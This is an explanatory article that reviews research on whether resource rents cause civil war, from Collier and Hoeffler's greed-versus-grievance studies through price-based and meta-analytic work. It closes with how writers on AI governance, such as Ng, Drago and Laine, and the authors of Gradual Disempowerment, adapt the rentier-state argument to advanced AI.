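# Resource rents, civil war and struggles over AI

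## The claim that resource wealth causes civil war, 1998–2006

The resource curse is the claim that wealth from oil, diamonds and other raw materials tends to worsen a country's growth, its government or its chances of peace. The claim about peace took its modern form in 1998, when the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler began to test statistically whether civil wars have economic causes. They later argued that wealth that armed people can seize pays for rebellions and can make them worth starting. *The Economist* and the *New York Times* soon picked up the idea. Some writers on AI governance now apply it to advanced AI, whose profits may also be large, concentrated and open to capture.

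A rent is income beyond what it takes to keep an asset or activity in use. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and the full cost of producing it is $20, the other $50 is rent. A rent is capturable when it goes to whoever takes control of its source, by force or by political power. Oil rent is easy to capture because a new owner with some engineers can keep pumping. A militia that seized a law firm's offices would not get the firm's high earnings, because the lawyers would soon leave.

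A civil war is an armed conflict between a state and an organised group inside it. Researchers have to set a minimum number of deaths, and because wars are rare, the choice can change their results. Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, counted conflicts with at least 1,000 combat-related deaths a year, and required each side to suffer at least 5% of those deaths so that massacres would not count as wars. Some other datasets include conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year.

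According to the grievance explanation of civil war, people rebel where they suffer serious injustice, such as exclusion from power or extreme inequality. According to the greed explanation, which its proponents later preferred to call "opportunity", rebellion happens where somebody can finance it and it is profitable. Collier (1999) pointed out in *Doing Well out of War* that asking the rebels does not settle the matter, because leaders who want diamonds and leaders who want justice will both talk about justice, which attracts recruits and foreign sympathy. He proposed to infer the causes from the kinds of country in which wars break out.

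### The rebel's calculation

The underlying rule comes from Collier and Hoeffler (1998), in *On Economic Causes of Civil War*: rebels go to war if the benefits they perceive outweigh the costs. A stripped-down version, simpler than their own model, is that fighting pays if

pR > Nw + F

Here p is the chance of winning, R the value of the prize, N the number of fighters, w the income each gives up during the war, and F the cost of getting started (the first rifles, trucks and wages). Economists call w the opportunity cost of fighting.

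Suppose 10,000 fighters each give up $500 a year in earnings for two years, or $10 million in total, and starting the rebellion costs another $5 million. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the prize has to exceed $150 million ($15 million divided by 0.1) for the rebellion to be worthwhile. If the same people could earn $5,000 a year, they would give up $100 million and the prize would have to exceed $1.05 billion. The same mine can therefore be worth fighting over in a poor country but not in a richer one.

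Collier and Hoeffler knew that many non-economists would find the idea that rebels weigh up lost wages fanciful. In reply, they cited the Russian civil war, in which four million men deserted from the Red and White armies. The desertion rate was ten times higher in summer, when peasants had a harvest to bring in, than in winter.

The inequality assumes that rebels are rewarded only at the end of the war. The 1998 paper made a similar assumption, which Collier and Hoeffler abandoned in 2004 because rebel groups often make a profit while still fighting. In the example, rebels who took $15 million from diamond diggers over the two years would break even without winning anything. But they would need $5 million before the first diamond came in, and much of the later dispute is about where that money comes from.

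A government can also spend oil revenue on soldiers, which lowers p, the rebels' chance of winning. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the prize has to exceed $300 million, rather than $150 million, for rebellion to be worthwhile. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether more oil should make war more likely.

Collier still had reasons to expect raw materials to favour rebels. Manufacturing depends on delicate networks of suppliers and information, so it tends not to survive extortion. A mine or plantation cannot move, often earns enough to bear heavy taxation, and sends its product down long rural roads where armed men can stop the trucks. Coffee beans and uncut stones are also unbranded, so rebels can sell them without too steep a discount.

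Collier also offered an explanation for why grievance rarely turns into war. Justice is a public good. If rebels overthrow a tyrant, the people who stayed at home benefit too, so each person would rather let others fight. Many people might join a large rebellion, but hardly anyone would join a small one, and every rebellion starts small. Recruits also have reason to wonder whether their leader would govern any better than the present ruler. Loot avoids most of these problems because a leader can hand it out at once and only to those who fight. This is a strong argument that spontaneous mass uprisings are unlikely, but it is weaker for movements that grow out of a church, a clan or a region, where people already trust one another. Collier acknowledged that rebel leaders can draw on such ties.

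### The test on 161 countries

The 2004 study covered 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, with 79 civil wars. Collier and Hoeffler divided the four decades into five-year episodes and asked whether a country's characteristics at or just before the start of an episode predicted the outbreak of a war within it. They left out episodes in which an old war was continuing. Missing data reduced their main sample to 688 episodes and 46 wars.

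They used a logit regression, which adds up a country's characteristics, each with its own weight, into a score W and converts the score into a probability with the formula e^W/(1 + e^W). They measured resource wealth by exports of primary commodities (raw materials and farm products) as a share of GDP. They suspected that this share might raise the risk up to a point and lower it afterwards, so they included both the share and its square. In their baseline model, a share of x contributed 18.9x − 29.4x² to the score, which is greatest when x is about a third.

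With other variables at their averages, the estimated risk of a war within five years was 1% for a country with no commodity exports and 22% for one at the export level where risk peaked. Risk fell at higher levels, and the coefficients imply about 10% for a country where such exports make up half of GDP. Collier and Hoeffler suggested that risk fell because a government as rich as Saudi Arabia's can make rebellion militarily hopeless. The pattern remained when they excluded Saudi Arabia and three other peaceful countries with very high exports.

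The estimated size of the effect changed between versions. In 1999 Collier reported that a country earning a quarter of its income from commodity exports had four times the risk of civil war of a country with none. The 2004 coefficients imply that the risk was roughly fifteen times as high. The raw averages show no effect, since commodity exports were worth 15% of GDP in countries about to have a war and 17% in the rest. But peaceful countries more often had very low or very high export shares.

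Measures of grievance predicted civil war poorly. Collier and Hoeffler tried indices of ethnic and religious division, democracy scores, and inequality of income and of land. Only "ethnic dominance", meaning that the largest ethnic group makes up 45–90% of the population, stayed in the baseline model, where it nearly doubled the risk. Ethnic and religious diversity combined made a country safer, perhaps because a rebel army finds it harder to recruit across such lines. In the abstract of a working-paper version, *Greed and grievance in civil wars*, Collier and Hoeffler (2002) concluded that greed "considerably outperforms grievance". They were more guarded in the published article, where they wrote of opportunity and conceded that the evidence did not imply that rebels were criminals, since a rebellion with sincere aims also needs money and recruits.

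Nobody can measure greed or opportunity across 161 countries, so the study used proxies, measurable things that should vary with them. Collier and Hoeffler acknowledged that most of these proxies fit more than one cause.

| Proxy | Reading as opportunity | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity exports as a share of GDP | Rebels can extort money from producers | Resource wealth corrupts government, which creates grievances |
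| Income per person | Recruits give up little by fighting | Poverty is a grievance in its own right |
| Boys' secondary schooling | Young men have better jobs to lose | Schooling changes attitudes |
| Time since the last war | Weapons and military skills decay | Hatred fades |

They had answers to some of these. For instance, if rebels were protesting against poverty, inequality should also have mattered, and it did not. But their analysis could not control for corruption, and they relied partly on case studies to interpret the link between commodity exports and war as extortion.

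The political scientist Michael Ross raised a different objection to the export share, a measure he had once used himself. In *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, Ross (2006) observed that the approach of war can raise the share by shrinking GDP, its denominator. A country with $2 billion of commodity exports and a GDP of $10 billion has a share of 20%. If investors who fear a war move their factories abroad and GDP drops to $8 billion, the share rises to 25% even though exports have not grown. War, or the expectation of it, would then be causing resource dependence. A third factor, such as weak courts, might also cause both dependence and war by scaring off manufacturers and leaving disputes to armed men. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem with tests based on price changes. Collier (2009), with Hoeffler and another co-author, overturned some of the earlier results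 and argued for "feasibility" in place of greed.

### Fearon's reanalysis

In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* (2005), James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, examined how much of Collier and Hoeffler's commodity result depended on how they had arranged their data. He reproduced a version of their model and then altered it one step at a time.

Fearon first examined the five-year periods. The theory doesn't require them to start in 1960 rather than 1961 or 1962, and the data record the year each war began. When he used one observation per country per year instead, the commodity result weakened sharply. The probability of so strong a result arising by chance rose from less than 0.1% to about 8%. Dropping any one of three other variables, none of which predicted war in the new arrangement, raised it above 10%.

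Missing data also affected the results. A regression discards every observation that lacks a figure for any of its variables, which removed 26 of 78 outbreaks of war from the sample, nearly all because data on earlier economic growth were missing. Those gaps are unlikely to be random, since countries in turmoil are bad at collecting statistics. Fearon filled them by multiple imputation, which estimates each missing figure several times from the rest of the data and combines the results. In the original model, the five-year risk of war rose from 1.1% for a country at the 10th percentile of commodity exports to 11% for one at the 90th. With the gaps filled, it rose from 2.3% to 7.4%. When he combined imputation with yearly observations, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

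He also could not find the hump. When he estimated the curve without assuming its shape, risk rose until exports reached 20 or 25% of GDP and then stayed roughly flat. So few countries had exports above 50% of GDP that almost any shape would have fitted there.

Fearon still thought that better funding for rebels most likely raises the risk of war. He thought the problem was the study's measure of resource wealth. Collier had told the press that "Diamonds are the guerrilla's best friend", but the World Bank figures behind the study leave out diamonds and illegal drugs. They consist mainly of cash crops and oil. Making large profits from either requires control of a national system of production or distribution, which rebels almost never have.

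Oil predicted civil war more reliably than commodities in general did. When Fearon dropped the weakest control variables from the analysis of yearly data, fuel exports still predicted war but total commodity exports did not. He and David Laitin had earlier found that countries earning more than a third of their export revenue from fuel had about twice the annual risk of other countries, after allowing for income and other factors. Rigterink (2010) reviewed the literature in *Natural resources and civil conflict* and similarly found the evidence fragile for natural resources as a single category but firmer for particular ones such as oil or diamonds.

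Fearon offered two explanations for why oil predicts war even though rebels cannot easily steal it. One is that oil producers have weak states for their level of income. A government that lives mainly on rents, which political scientists call a rentier state, has little need to tax its people, so it never develops the offices and local knowledge that taxation requires. It may be rich and still not know what is happening in the country's hills. In the inequality, rebels therefore face a higher p than they would in an equally rich country without oil.

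His other explanation is that the state is a prize. Oil revenue flows to whoever controls the government or the producing region, so oil raises R. This can motivate rebels who hold no wells during the war, as long as they expect to own the wells, or control the ministry that taxes them, afterwards.

Fearon could test the weak-state explanation only indirectly. Using investors' ratings of 115 governments, he found that oil exporters had a worse reputation for honouring contracts than their income would predict. Ross was not convinced that this measures state weakness. An oil company cannot move its wells once it has paid for them, so governments are always tempted to break its contract, and a capable government can do so as easily as a weak one.

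Ross also tested whether resource revenue leads to war by making control of the state more valuable, with mixed results. Rebellions aimed at the central government were more common where oil, or diamonds from deep mines, brought in large revenues. But if government revenue attracts rebels, revenue from other sources should too, and neither the government's share of the economy nor its non-tax income showed a consistent link with war. Oil revenue may survive a violent change of ruler better than most income does. Ross called the pattern odd and left the question open.

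### Who pays for the first rifles

Country-level regressions cannot show how a particular rebel group got its start-up money. Ross had looked for this in the histories of individual wars in his 2004 article *How Do Natural Resources Influence Civil War?* He picked thirteen recent wars in which resources were "most likely" to have played a role. If a mechanism left no trace even in these wars, it is probably uncommon elsewhere. Finding a mechanism in them is less informative, because thirteen hand-picked wars cannot show how often it operates in general.

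Ross stated seven hypotheses and the evidence to expect if each were true. Three concerned how wars start: rebels loot resources to pay their start-up costs, extraction wrongs local people until they rebel, and resource-rich regions try to secede. The other four concerned how long wars last and how deadly they are. The evidence did not support looting or local grievance, the two most popular accounts of how resources start wars. The looting result did more damage to the original theory, which centred on start-up finance.

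Ross did observe attempts at secession, and he found mechanisms that others had not foreseen. In some wars, resources drew in foreign powers. In others, rebels raised money by selling what Ross called "booty futures", the right to extract resources that they had not yet captured.

A rebel group can raise the first $5 million by selling a booty future. In the earlier example, the group has a one-in-ten chance of winning a mine worth $150 million. A foreign company or government that doesn't mind the gamble could reasonably pay $5 million in advance for a third of the mine, because a one-in-ten chance of $50 million is worth that much. The rebels can then buy rifles before they hold any territory. Fearon noted that booty futures in oil had helped with start-up costs in only one of the thirteen wars, that of the Republic of Congo in 1997, and he doubted that the practice was common.

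### Lootable resources, oil and the length of wars

Much of the confusion in the early studies came from treating all resources alike. A lootable resource is one that small groups with little equipment can extract and sell. Secondary diamonds are lootable because they lie near the surface, often in river gravel, where a few unskilled men with shovels can dig them up. Primary diamonds are much harder to loot, since they come from deep shafts that usually belong to large firms or governments. Oil is unlootable in this sense, although rebels can extort money from a company by threatening its pipelines or staff.

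In theory, lootable resources should lengthen wars, because they give the weaker side an income and may make fighting more profitable than peace. In a dataset of Fearon's that Ross re-examined, wars in which rebels sold contraband such as gemstones or drugs lasted 16.6 years on average, against 7.5 years for the rest. The difference persisted when Ross changed the statistical method or removed the three longest contraband wars. A country's total production of fuel or diamonds had no clear connection with how long its wars lasted, so what matters seems to be whether the rebels themselves sell the resources.

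Even so, long wars may lead to contraband sales rather than the other way around, because a group that has fought for a decade has had time to set up mines and smuggling routes. Rebels in Afghanistan fought for four years before they sold contraband in large quantities, those in Angola for ten, and those in Colombia for almost twenty. Contraband therefore cannot explain why these wars started, and Ross was not yet sure that it explained why they continued.

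The evidence on oil concerns the outbreak of wars. Ross replaced the export share with an estimate of rent per person, which is the world price less the cost of extraction, multiplied by the quantity produced and divided by the population. A collapse in manufacturing hardly affects this measure. He tested it against nine definitions of civil war, with thresholds starting at 25 deaths a year, and rents in countries with onshore fuel production predicted the outbreak of war under all nine. A country with no fuel rents had a 0.92% yearly risk of war, and one with $1,000 of rents per person had a 1.8% risk. These figures hold national income constant, but a real oil discovery would change it. Ross estimated that the added risk would disappear if $1,000 of new rents per person were invested well enough to raise income per person by $2,150.

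The best-supported mechanism was separatism. A region with oil can expect to be richer if it secedes, so R is the value of independence, and rebels don't need to capture the capital to gain it. Fuel rents were associated with separatist wars when production was onshore but not when it was offshore, where a breakaway region would have a weaker claim. Of 22 separatist conflicts in petroleum-producing states, 13 took place in regions that had some of the petroleum, including Aceh in Indonesia and Biafra in Nigeria.

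Diamonds do not fit this division. Deep-mined diamonds, which rebels can hardly dig, predicted the outbreak of war under eight of the nine definitions. Diamonds that anyone can dig predicted only separatist wars, and none of the separatist regions in question had any diamonds. Ross did not have a good explanation for this, and there may be nothing to explain, because only twelve wars began in countries with significant diamond production. Without the Democratic Republic of Congo, the link between deep-mined diamonds and war is no longer statistically significant. The oil result rests on 29 wars in petroleum-rich states, but it also loses significance without the two wars that began in Iran in 1978 and 1979.

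## What later tests found, 2009–2025

Collier and Hoeffler first asked whether rebels act from greed or grievance. By 2009 they thought it mattered more whether a rebellion was possible. In *Beyond greed and grievance*, Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009) proposed the "feasibility hypothesis", which holds that a rebellion will occur where people can finance it and survive the army's response. Its aims depend on who takes the opportunity first, which may be a political movement, a religious sect or a gang.

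Their argument is based on the cost of an army. The Tamil Tigers, a rebel group in Sri Lanka, spent an estimated $200–350 million a year, equal to 20–34% of the output of the region they controlled. Britain's Conservative Party, a well-funded opposition at the time, spent about $50 million, or 0.002% of British GDP. Many groups hate their government, but very few can raise money on the Tigers' scale.

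The new regression covered 71 wars between 1965 and 2004. An average country had a 4.6% risk of war within five years. Doubling the share of young men in the population raised that to 19.7%, and mountains raised Nepal's estimated risk from 3.5% to 7%. Neither result quite reached statistical significance, and both could also reflect grievance, since mountain regions may be poor and older people may exploit the young. Grievance is a less likely explanation for the effect of the French security guarantee. Until 1999 France in effect protected the governments of its former African colonies, and their estimated risk was 2.6%, compared with 8.2% without the guarantee. This estimate is rough because only about four wars began in those countries.

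Commodity exports mattered less than in the 2004 study. The estimated risk of civil war was 2.2% for a country with no commodity exports and 5.0% at the export level where risk peaked, compared with 1% and 22% in the earlier study. The link was significant only at the 10% level, and it weakened or disappeared in several checks, including one that filled in missing data to cover all 84 known wars. Collier and colleagues attributed the weak result to official trade figures, which omit the smuggled drugs, gems and timber that helped pay for wars in Afghanistan and Cambodia. Their explanation is plausible, but in giving it they conceded Fearon's complaint about the export data.

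### From countries to world prices

By then many researchers were coming to doubt comparisons between countries. Berman, Couttenier and colleagues pointed out in *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa* (2017) that resource-rich and resource-poor countries also differ in geography, population and politics, and no regression can control for every difference. The alternative was to follow the same places over time as world prices changed. A guerrilla attack in a Colombian coffee district has almost no effect on the world price of coffee, so if attacks there are correlated with the price, they are unlikely to be causing it to change.

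The usual design is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the oil price doubles, and yearly attacks rise from 10 to 14 in oil districts and from 10 to 11 elsewhere. The oil districts would probably have had one extra attack anyway, so the estimated effect of the price is three attacks. In a regression this becomes

conflict in place i and year t = δ_i + γ_t + β × price + error

where δ_i stands for everything permanent about the place, γ_t for everything that affected all places that year, and β for the effect of the price.

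This design can detect only fairly quick effects. If oil revenue weakens a country's tax offices over forty years, δ_i absorbs most of the damage and researchers will not see it. The price studies therefore provide little evidence about Fearon's weak-state explanation.

### Coffee, oil and the cost of fighting

The economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó worked out why the type of commodity should matter. Producing coffee takes many workers, whose wages rise with its price, while producing oil takes expensive equipment and few workers. A higher price for either good creates more wealth to steal, but a higher coffee price also makes people more reluctant to give up their jobs and fight.

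Suppose a region has 1,000 workers who each earn $1,000 from coffee, and oil brings in another $1 million, for a total income of $2 million. If a fighter can steal 0.05% of that total, fighting and working both pay $1,000. If oil income then doubles, the total rises to $3 million, so a fighter takes $1,500 while a worker still earns $1,000. If wages double instead, the total is also $3 million and a fighter again takes $1,500, but a worker earns $2,000. Fighting therefore pays better than work only after the oil boom. The contrast is sharper in the Dal Bós' full model, because an oil boom draws capital out of farming and pushes wages down.

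Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested this prediction in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the army were already at war. They counted attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 and asked whether violence changed more in places that produced more coffee or oil.

Their final estimates appeared in 2013. The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, which led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths in the average coffee municipality than in places without coffee. Wages and working hours also fell furthest in coffee areas, as the theory requires. When the price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 14% in the average oil municipality.

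The oil money reached armed groups partly through local government. Higher oil prices raised the revenue of oil municipalities, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased there. In one case Dube and Vargas cite, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets. Other armed groups stole oil, drilling so many holes in the country's main pipeline that people called it "the flute".

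Dube and Vargas also checked whether ruined coffee farmers had switched to coca, the raw material of cocaine, and brought in the violence of the drug trade. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas. The pattern also held for other goods. Violence fell when prices rose for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, and increased when prices rose for coal and gold. The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. In the 2008 draft, the same collapse in coffee prices had produced only 4% more guerrilla attacks and 7% more paramilitary attacks.

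### The average of 46 natural experiments

Studies outside Colombia disagreed. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Blair, Christensen and Rudkin searched 3,346 studies and kept the 46 that used changes in world prices as a natural experiment. They could put the results of 37 of these on a common scale, which gave them 88 estimates.

An effect of 0.010 on this scale means conflict rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation when the price rises by one standard deviation. The table gives standard errors in brackets. As a rule of thumb, an estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero if it is at least twice its standard error. The middle column of results gives the average for these studies. The last column allows the true effect to differ between studies, and is the better guide to places that nobody has studied.

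| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average for these studies | Allowing true effects to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 88 | −0.001 (0.004) | 0.004 (0.005) |
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 (0.001) | −0.009 (0.007) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010 (0.003) | 0.010 (0.003) |
| Artisanal minerals | 16 | 0.004 (0.002) | 0.004 (0.002) |
| Industrially mined minerals | 4 | 0.000 (0.001) | 0.003 (0.003) |
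| Several types together | 10 | 0.004 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.018) |

Commodity prices as a whole have no detectable effect on conflict, because the effects of different goods cancel out. Higher farm prices reduce conflict, and higher oil prices increase it. This counts against the idea that any valuable export makes a state or region worth fighting over. Artisanal minerals, which individuals or small groups dig up with little equipment, could in theory either raise or lower conflict. Mining them employs many people, which should discourage fighting, but they are also easy to loot, which should encourage it. The effect of looting seems slightly stronger.

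The effects look tiny on this scale but can be large in practice because commodity prices swing so much. Blair and colleagues calculate that the 116% rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2000 would have increased paramilitary attacks in Colombia's oil areas by about 16%. A 191% rise in coffee prices would have cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. The coffee figure uses the larger of the two farm estimates, and the smaller one would give less than half that reduction.

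Farm products vary widely, which is why their second estimate is so uncertain. In the Philippines, for example, higher banana prices worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit but not where smallholders did. Since the crop is the same, the difference probably lies in who earns the money. The result for artisanal minerals is more fragile, and it loses statistical significance if one very precise study of diamonds gets less weight.

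The oil result is the best supported in the table, but it mostly concerns local violence in countries that were already violent. Only two of the 13 oil estimates measure the outbreak of conflict, while the rest measure its presence or intensity. The four that compare whole countries average 0.005 with a standard error of 0.007, which is consistent with no effect. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that a rise in oil prices worsens fighting near the oil, but much weaker evidence that it starts civil wars.

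### Fighting around African mines

Berman and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 55 km across and recorded mining and violence in each from 1997 to 2010. Their data covered 14 minerals and mostly large industrial mines. When the price of the local mineral rose by one standard deviation, the yearly chance of violence in a mining square rose from 16.9% to 22.5%. They estimate that the sharp rise in mineral prices over those years, largely due to demand from China and India, accounts for 14–24% of the average level of violence across African countries. Their count of violence includes riots and protests and has no minimum number of deaths, so the estimate covers more than civil war.

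They also looked for signs that mines pay for fighting elsewhere. After a rebel group captured a mining area, its fighting activity roughly tripled. This alone would not prove much, because a group that is growing stronger will both win and fight more battles. But rebel groups also spread their operations beyond their ethnic homeland when world prices rose for the minerals mined there, and a group's strength does not affect those prices. Together the two results are good evidence for the feasibility view, at least for wars already under way.

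Rebels can profit from a mine without running it. In 2003–2004 the company AngloGold Ashanti gave money and transport to an armed group that controlled a gold district in the Democratic Republic of Congo. How armed groups profit also depends on the mineral's physical form. Vanden Eynde and Vargas note in *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict* that armed groups tax coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, at the mine. Gold is easy to hide, so the groups tax what miners spend in nearby settlements instead.

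Rigterink, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Competition and Violent Conflict in Africa*, doubt that most violence near mines involves rebels. Of 4,721 violent events within 5 km of an industrial mine between 1997 and 2020, 52% took place outside any zone of armed conflict. Riots made up 47%, and fighting between armed forces or groups made up 21%. They argue that much of this violence comes from rivalry between mining companies and artisanal miners who want the same ore.

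Nobody has a complete map of artisanal mining in Africa, so the researchers trained a machine-learning model on the geology of three well-surveyed regions to predict where small-scale mining is feasible across the continent. Around industrial mines, a price rise increased the probability of conflict about three times as much where artisanal mining was feasible as where it was not. From this they estimate that rivalry between industrial and artisanal miners explains 31–55% of the link between mining and conflict. The estimate is rough because it counts all the price-driven violence in places where the two kinds of mining overlap, and some of that may involve rebels.

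Case studies make the mechanism more believable. At Tenke Fungurume, a copper and cobalt mine in Congo, violence in 2005, 2009 and 2019 followed spikes in the cobalt price. Soldiers and police expelled artisanal miners, who rioted and later returned, often after bribing the soldiers on guard. There was no serious violence at nearby Kipushi, where most of the ore is too deep to dig by hand and the operators let local people work the waste heaps. The conflict at Tenke Fungurume was a struggle over a capturable rent, but the people involved were not trying to overthrow the government or secede.

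### When rents keep the peace

Discoveries offer another test of the theory because nobody can predict exactly when a company will find a giant deposit. In *Resource Discovery and Conflict in Africa*, Arezki, Bhattacharyya and Mamo (2015) also compared small squares of land, using large oil and mineral discoveries in 47 African countries from 1946 to 2008. They found no evidence that discoveries trigger conflict. Satellite images showed brighter lights at night near the new deposits, a sign of higher incomes, and those incomes may have made fighting less attractive.

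This contradicts Berman and colleagues less than it seems to, because a deposit earns no money until a mine opens. When Arezki and colleagues looked at whether conflict was present, rather than whether it broke out, their estimate was negative for the first four years after a discovery and then turned positive, peaking at eight years. They suggest that production had started by then. They also had only 84 outbreaks with more than 25 deaths, spread over some 10,000 squares, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Among national studies of oil discoveries, one found more conflict and another found no change.

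Large rents may also help a government prevent war. Basedau and Lay (2009), in *Resource curse or rentier peace?*, distinguish a country's dependence on oil from its oil revenue per person. Two countries might each get half their income from oil, but if one receives $300 per citizen and the other $20,000, only the second can afford generous public services and a large security force. In their regressions, countries with high oil wealth per person tended to have less violence. The stable oil states distributed the money broadly, spent heavily on security and were protected by foreign powers. Basedau and Lay had also expected patronage (favours for well-connected supporters) to matter, but it was no more typical of these states than of poorer oil producers.

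Paine (2016), in *Rethinking the Conflict "Resource Curse"*, questions the common practice of comparing oil producers with other countries at the same level of income. Oil raises income, and higher income may prevent war, so this comparison removes part of oil's effect. A country that grew rich from oil looks prone to war beside one that grew rich from manufacturing, although it may be less prone to war than it would have been without oil. When Paine dropped the income control, oil wealth was associated with fewer wars over the central government. This result fits poorly with the idea of the state as prize, but it does not bear on separatist wars, where the earlier evidence on oil was strongest.

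Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin (2025), in *Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict*, offer a theory of how foreign protection works. An attacker considers seizing a resource, and a powerful outsider who benefits from the present owner will step in if the expected loss exceeds the cost of intervening. In the simplest version, intervention always succeeds. The attacker therefore strikes only if the expected gain exceeds its own costs and the outsider will find it too expensive to help. If each side's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to M, the probability of war is

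(pR/M) × (1 − pR/M)

where p is the attacker's chance of winning without intervention and R is the value of the resource, as in the rebel's calculation.

Suppose p is one half and M is $1 billion. The chance of war is 16% for a resource worth $400 million and 25% for one worth $1 billion. It falls to 9% at $1.8 billion and is zero above $2 billion, because the outsider would always intervene. War is therefore most likely when a resource is valuable enough to attack but not enough for an outsider to defend it. The paper applies the model to American oil interests in the Middle East and to China's role in Congo.

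This result is theoretical, and a companion paper describes its own statistical evidence as suggestive. The result also requires an outsider with a strong interest in the current owner, and outsiders sometimes back the attacker instead, as buyers of booty futures do. The low risk in France's former colonies does fit the idea that a credible protector deters rebellion, whatever its reason for offering protection.

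Nearly all of this evidence comes from poor and middle-income countries. Of the 37 studies that Blair and colleagues could combine, 20 covered only Africa, four only South America, four only Asia, two only North America and none only Europe. The other seven spanned several continents. Average income per person in the samples was about $3,900, compared with $9,400 for all countries in 1995. The sampled countries were also about two-thirds more prone to war than the world as a whole.

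## How writers on AI took up the idea, 2023–2026

The term "resource curse" covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people because it does not depend on them for taxes. The second is that resource rents cause civil war. Either can be true without the other. A neglected population may be too closely policed to rebel, and rebels may fight over a diamond field in a country whose government taxes its farmers heavily. Writers on AI have mostly borrowed the claim about neglect. The few who predict violence give other reasons for it, and none builds on Collier and Hoeffler's or Ross's explanations of civil war.

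The computer scientist Andrew Ng made an early version of the comparison in a letter, *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. He imagines the ruler of an oil-rich country who hires foreign contractors to pump the oil and spends the proceeds on security forces. Most of the population adds little to the ruler's income, so the ruler has little reason to provide schools or respect civil rights. Ng worries that if AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people, much of humanity could end up in the same position, particularly in less democratic countries.

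Ng does mention war, quoting the World Bank's statement that developing countries that depend heavily on primary commodities face "substantially higher risks of violent conflict and poor governance". This is close to Collier and Hoeffler's original claim, and it relies on the same broad category of commodities that Fearon found to be a fragile predictor. But Ng uses only the part about governance. Nobody in his scenario rebels, and his remedy is to make AI tools cheap and teach as many people as possible to use them, so that those people keep their economic value. He doubts that the market will do this unaided. When the investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI companies, like Tesla, want as many customers as they can get, Ng replied that Tesla sells few cars to people with no earnings.

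### Rulers who no longer need taxpayers

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the comparison at length in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The essays concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do. They begin with two reasons why governments and companies treat ordinary people well. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A government that taxes wages, for example, gets back some of the cost of a school when the pupils grow up and earn more.

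They argue that AGI is more like oil than the steam engine. It takes immense capital to develop, and a few AI companies, governments and suppliers of chips and electricity will probably control it. Above all, earning rents from AGI will not require a productive population. They expect companies to replace their staff and governments to tax AI companies instead of wages, leaving neither with a financial reason to invest in people.

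Drago and Laine suggest looking at government revenue to tell whether this is happening. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If other countries start to depend on AI for revenue as these three depend on oil and mining, the curse is taking hold. The test is concrete, but Norway and Congo have nearly the same share and treat their citizens very differently, so the share alone predicts little about how a government will treat its people.

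Drago and Laine cite research in which countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the political damage of oil discoveries. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. This is encouraging for the United States and other established democracies, but Drago and Laine think AI will be harder to withstand than oil. Oil runs out eventually, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An AI state also might not need people to run its ministries and its army. The analogy with oil doesn't support this second reason, because no oil state has ever been able to do without its officials and soldiers.

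A reader of the LessWrong forum post announcing *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions made the difference. The same weakness led conflict researchers to stop comparing countries and follow prices instead. The reply cited the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, and the historian Frederick Cooper, who called oil production a "spigot economy" in which "whoever controls access to the tap, collects the rent". Cooper's phrase comes close to the idea of the state as prize, since a tap that pays whoever holds it is worth taking, but the reply uses the passage only to explain how oil revenue deforms a government.

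*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes less use of the rentier state. The paper is about how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover by AI. States depend on citizens for taxes, but also for soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and for officials and judges who use discretion in applying the law. Rentier states show what happens when a government depends less on taxes. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. AI could make states less dependent on citizens in all these ways at once. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that rulers would stay in charge, since politicians may come to rely on AI to advise them and to draft and interpret laws. In the more extreme versions of gradual disempowerment, it is hard to say that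 anyone has won, whereas Drago and Laine mostly imagine human winners, at least for a while.

### Revolt and welfare

Some oil states spend generously on their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2024) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two countries that were very poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource rents, slightly above $8,000 per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to keep the money for a small circle unless they are frightened by a movement that aims to overthrow the whole regime, in which case they buy off the population with public services.

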